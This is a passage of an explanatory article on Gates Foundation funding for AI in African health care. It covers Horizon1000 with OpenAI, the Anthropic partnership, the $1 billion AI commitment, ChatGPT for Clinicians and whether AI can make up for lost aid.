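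The foundation's partnership with Anthropic averages $50 million a year, as much as Horizon1000's entire budget, but covers more countries and purposes. The two programmes are separate, and there is no known plan for Anthropic to supply Horizon1000's clinics. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and the foundation intend to collect and label better data in African languages and release them publicly for other companies to use. If the data include Kinyarwanda, OpenAI could use them to improve the advice its models give in Rwanda. Public data would also make it easier for Rwanda to change suppliers, since any company could train on them.

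### At least $1 billion for AI

On 15 September the foundation committed at least $1 billion to AI over two years, and Suzman told Bishop that he expected the figure to grow. The foundation plans to give about 40% each to education and health care, and 10% to farming. The remaining 10% is for the groundwork AI tools need, including datasets in languages they handle badly. The announcement, reprinted in allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), came with the foundation's yearly Goalkeepers report.

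| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | April 2025 | Up to $7.5 million | 3 years | $2.5 million |
| Horizon1000, with OpenAI | January 2026 | $50 million | 2 to 3 years | $17 to $25 million |
| Partnership with Anthropic | May 2026 | $200 million | 4 years | $50 million |
| AI commitment | September 2026 | At least $1 billion | 2 years | $500 million |

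These amounts may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The announcement does not name Horizon1000, but the programme would fit two of the details given. According to the announcement, the money will go to partners already at work, and its uses include clinical decision support for frontline health workers. Even if Horizon1000's whole $50 million came from the new commitment, it would be only an eighth of the $400 million for health, so most of that money must be for other things, such as tools for maternity care and the discovery of drugs and vaccines.

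Pollard said the health money would support, for example, a tool that double-checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms, which sounds very much like AI Consult. Continuing to fund such tools after an inconclusive trial is reasonable, but the foundation could also afford to settle whether they reduce treatment failures. A trial able to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% would need about 36,000 patients. At an assumed $100 to follow each patient, it would cost $3.6 million, less than 1% of the health money.

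The Goalkeepers report also calls for countries and communities to decide how their data are managed and protected, allAfrica reported. In the dispute over patients' records, critics of Horizon1000 had asked for much the same in the months after the launch. The foundation could act on this principle by publishing the data terms of its programme with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's product for clinicians

Health workers in Africa might also get an OpenAI tool without Horizon1000. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians, which helps with medical research and documentation. It is free for American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists once OpenAI has verified them. At the launch OpenAI said it planned to pilot access in other countries in the coming months through the Better Evidence Network, subject to local rules. EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI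 had set no fixed date. No African pilot site is known, nor is any connection between the pilot and Horizon1000.

Before the release, physicians advising OpenAI reviewed 6,924 conversations with the product and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. Reviewers of the early AI Consult found potentially harmful advice in about 8% of responses. The two rates are not directly comparable because the reviews used different questions and standards, and neither rate measures patient outcomes.

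If OpenAI verified only the professions on its American list, it would leave out the nurses and community health workers who give most primary care in Rwanda, and perhaps Kenya's clinical officers too. Clinicians would also have to open a separate chat application. The first version of AI Consult similarly required them to press a button, and many clinicians at Penda often left it unused.

### AI and the lost aid

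In January, after a warning that aid cuts had contributed to a rise in child deaths, Gates said that with AI "we can get back on track", according to ITWeb Africa's *Gates, OpenAI unite for $50m AI health initiative in Africa*. In September Suzman told Bishop that efficiencies from AI could not make up for the lost aid.

Gates was talking about results, while Suzman was talking about money. Child deaths could start falling again without a full recovery in aid if new vaccines and medicines arrive. On money, the figures clearly support Suzman. Health aid fell by about $13 billion in 2025, and the foundation's new commitment provides about $200 million a year for AI in health. Each dollar would have to produce $65 in savings or extra care to fill the gap.

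The only saving measured in the Nairobi trial was 15 cents on antibiotics for every 4 cents spent on the model. Even if that result holds up, it is a saving of less than $4 per dollar spent, not counting the cost of engineers and training. Drug discovery might eventually bring a much higher return, but clinics that lost their funding in 2025 need help sooner.

The foundation is not relying on AI to replace aid. Suzman told Pollard that he would keep pressing Congress and the Trump administration to lead on foreign assistance, adding, "We haven't given up on the U.S." He also called the $1 billion a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products. Suzman's view is the safer basis for a health minister's budget next year, because governments have to pay for salaries and medicines now and Horizon1000 has not yet reported any savings.
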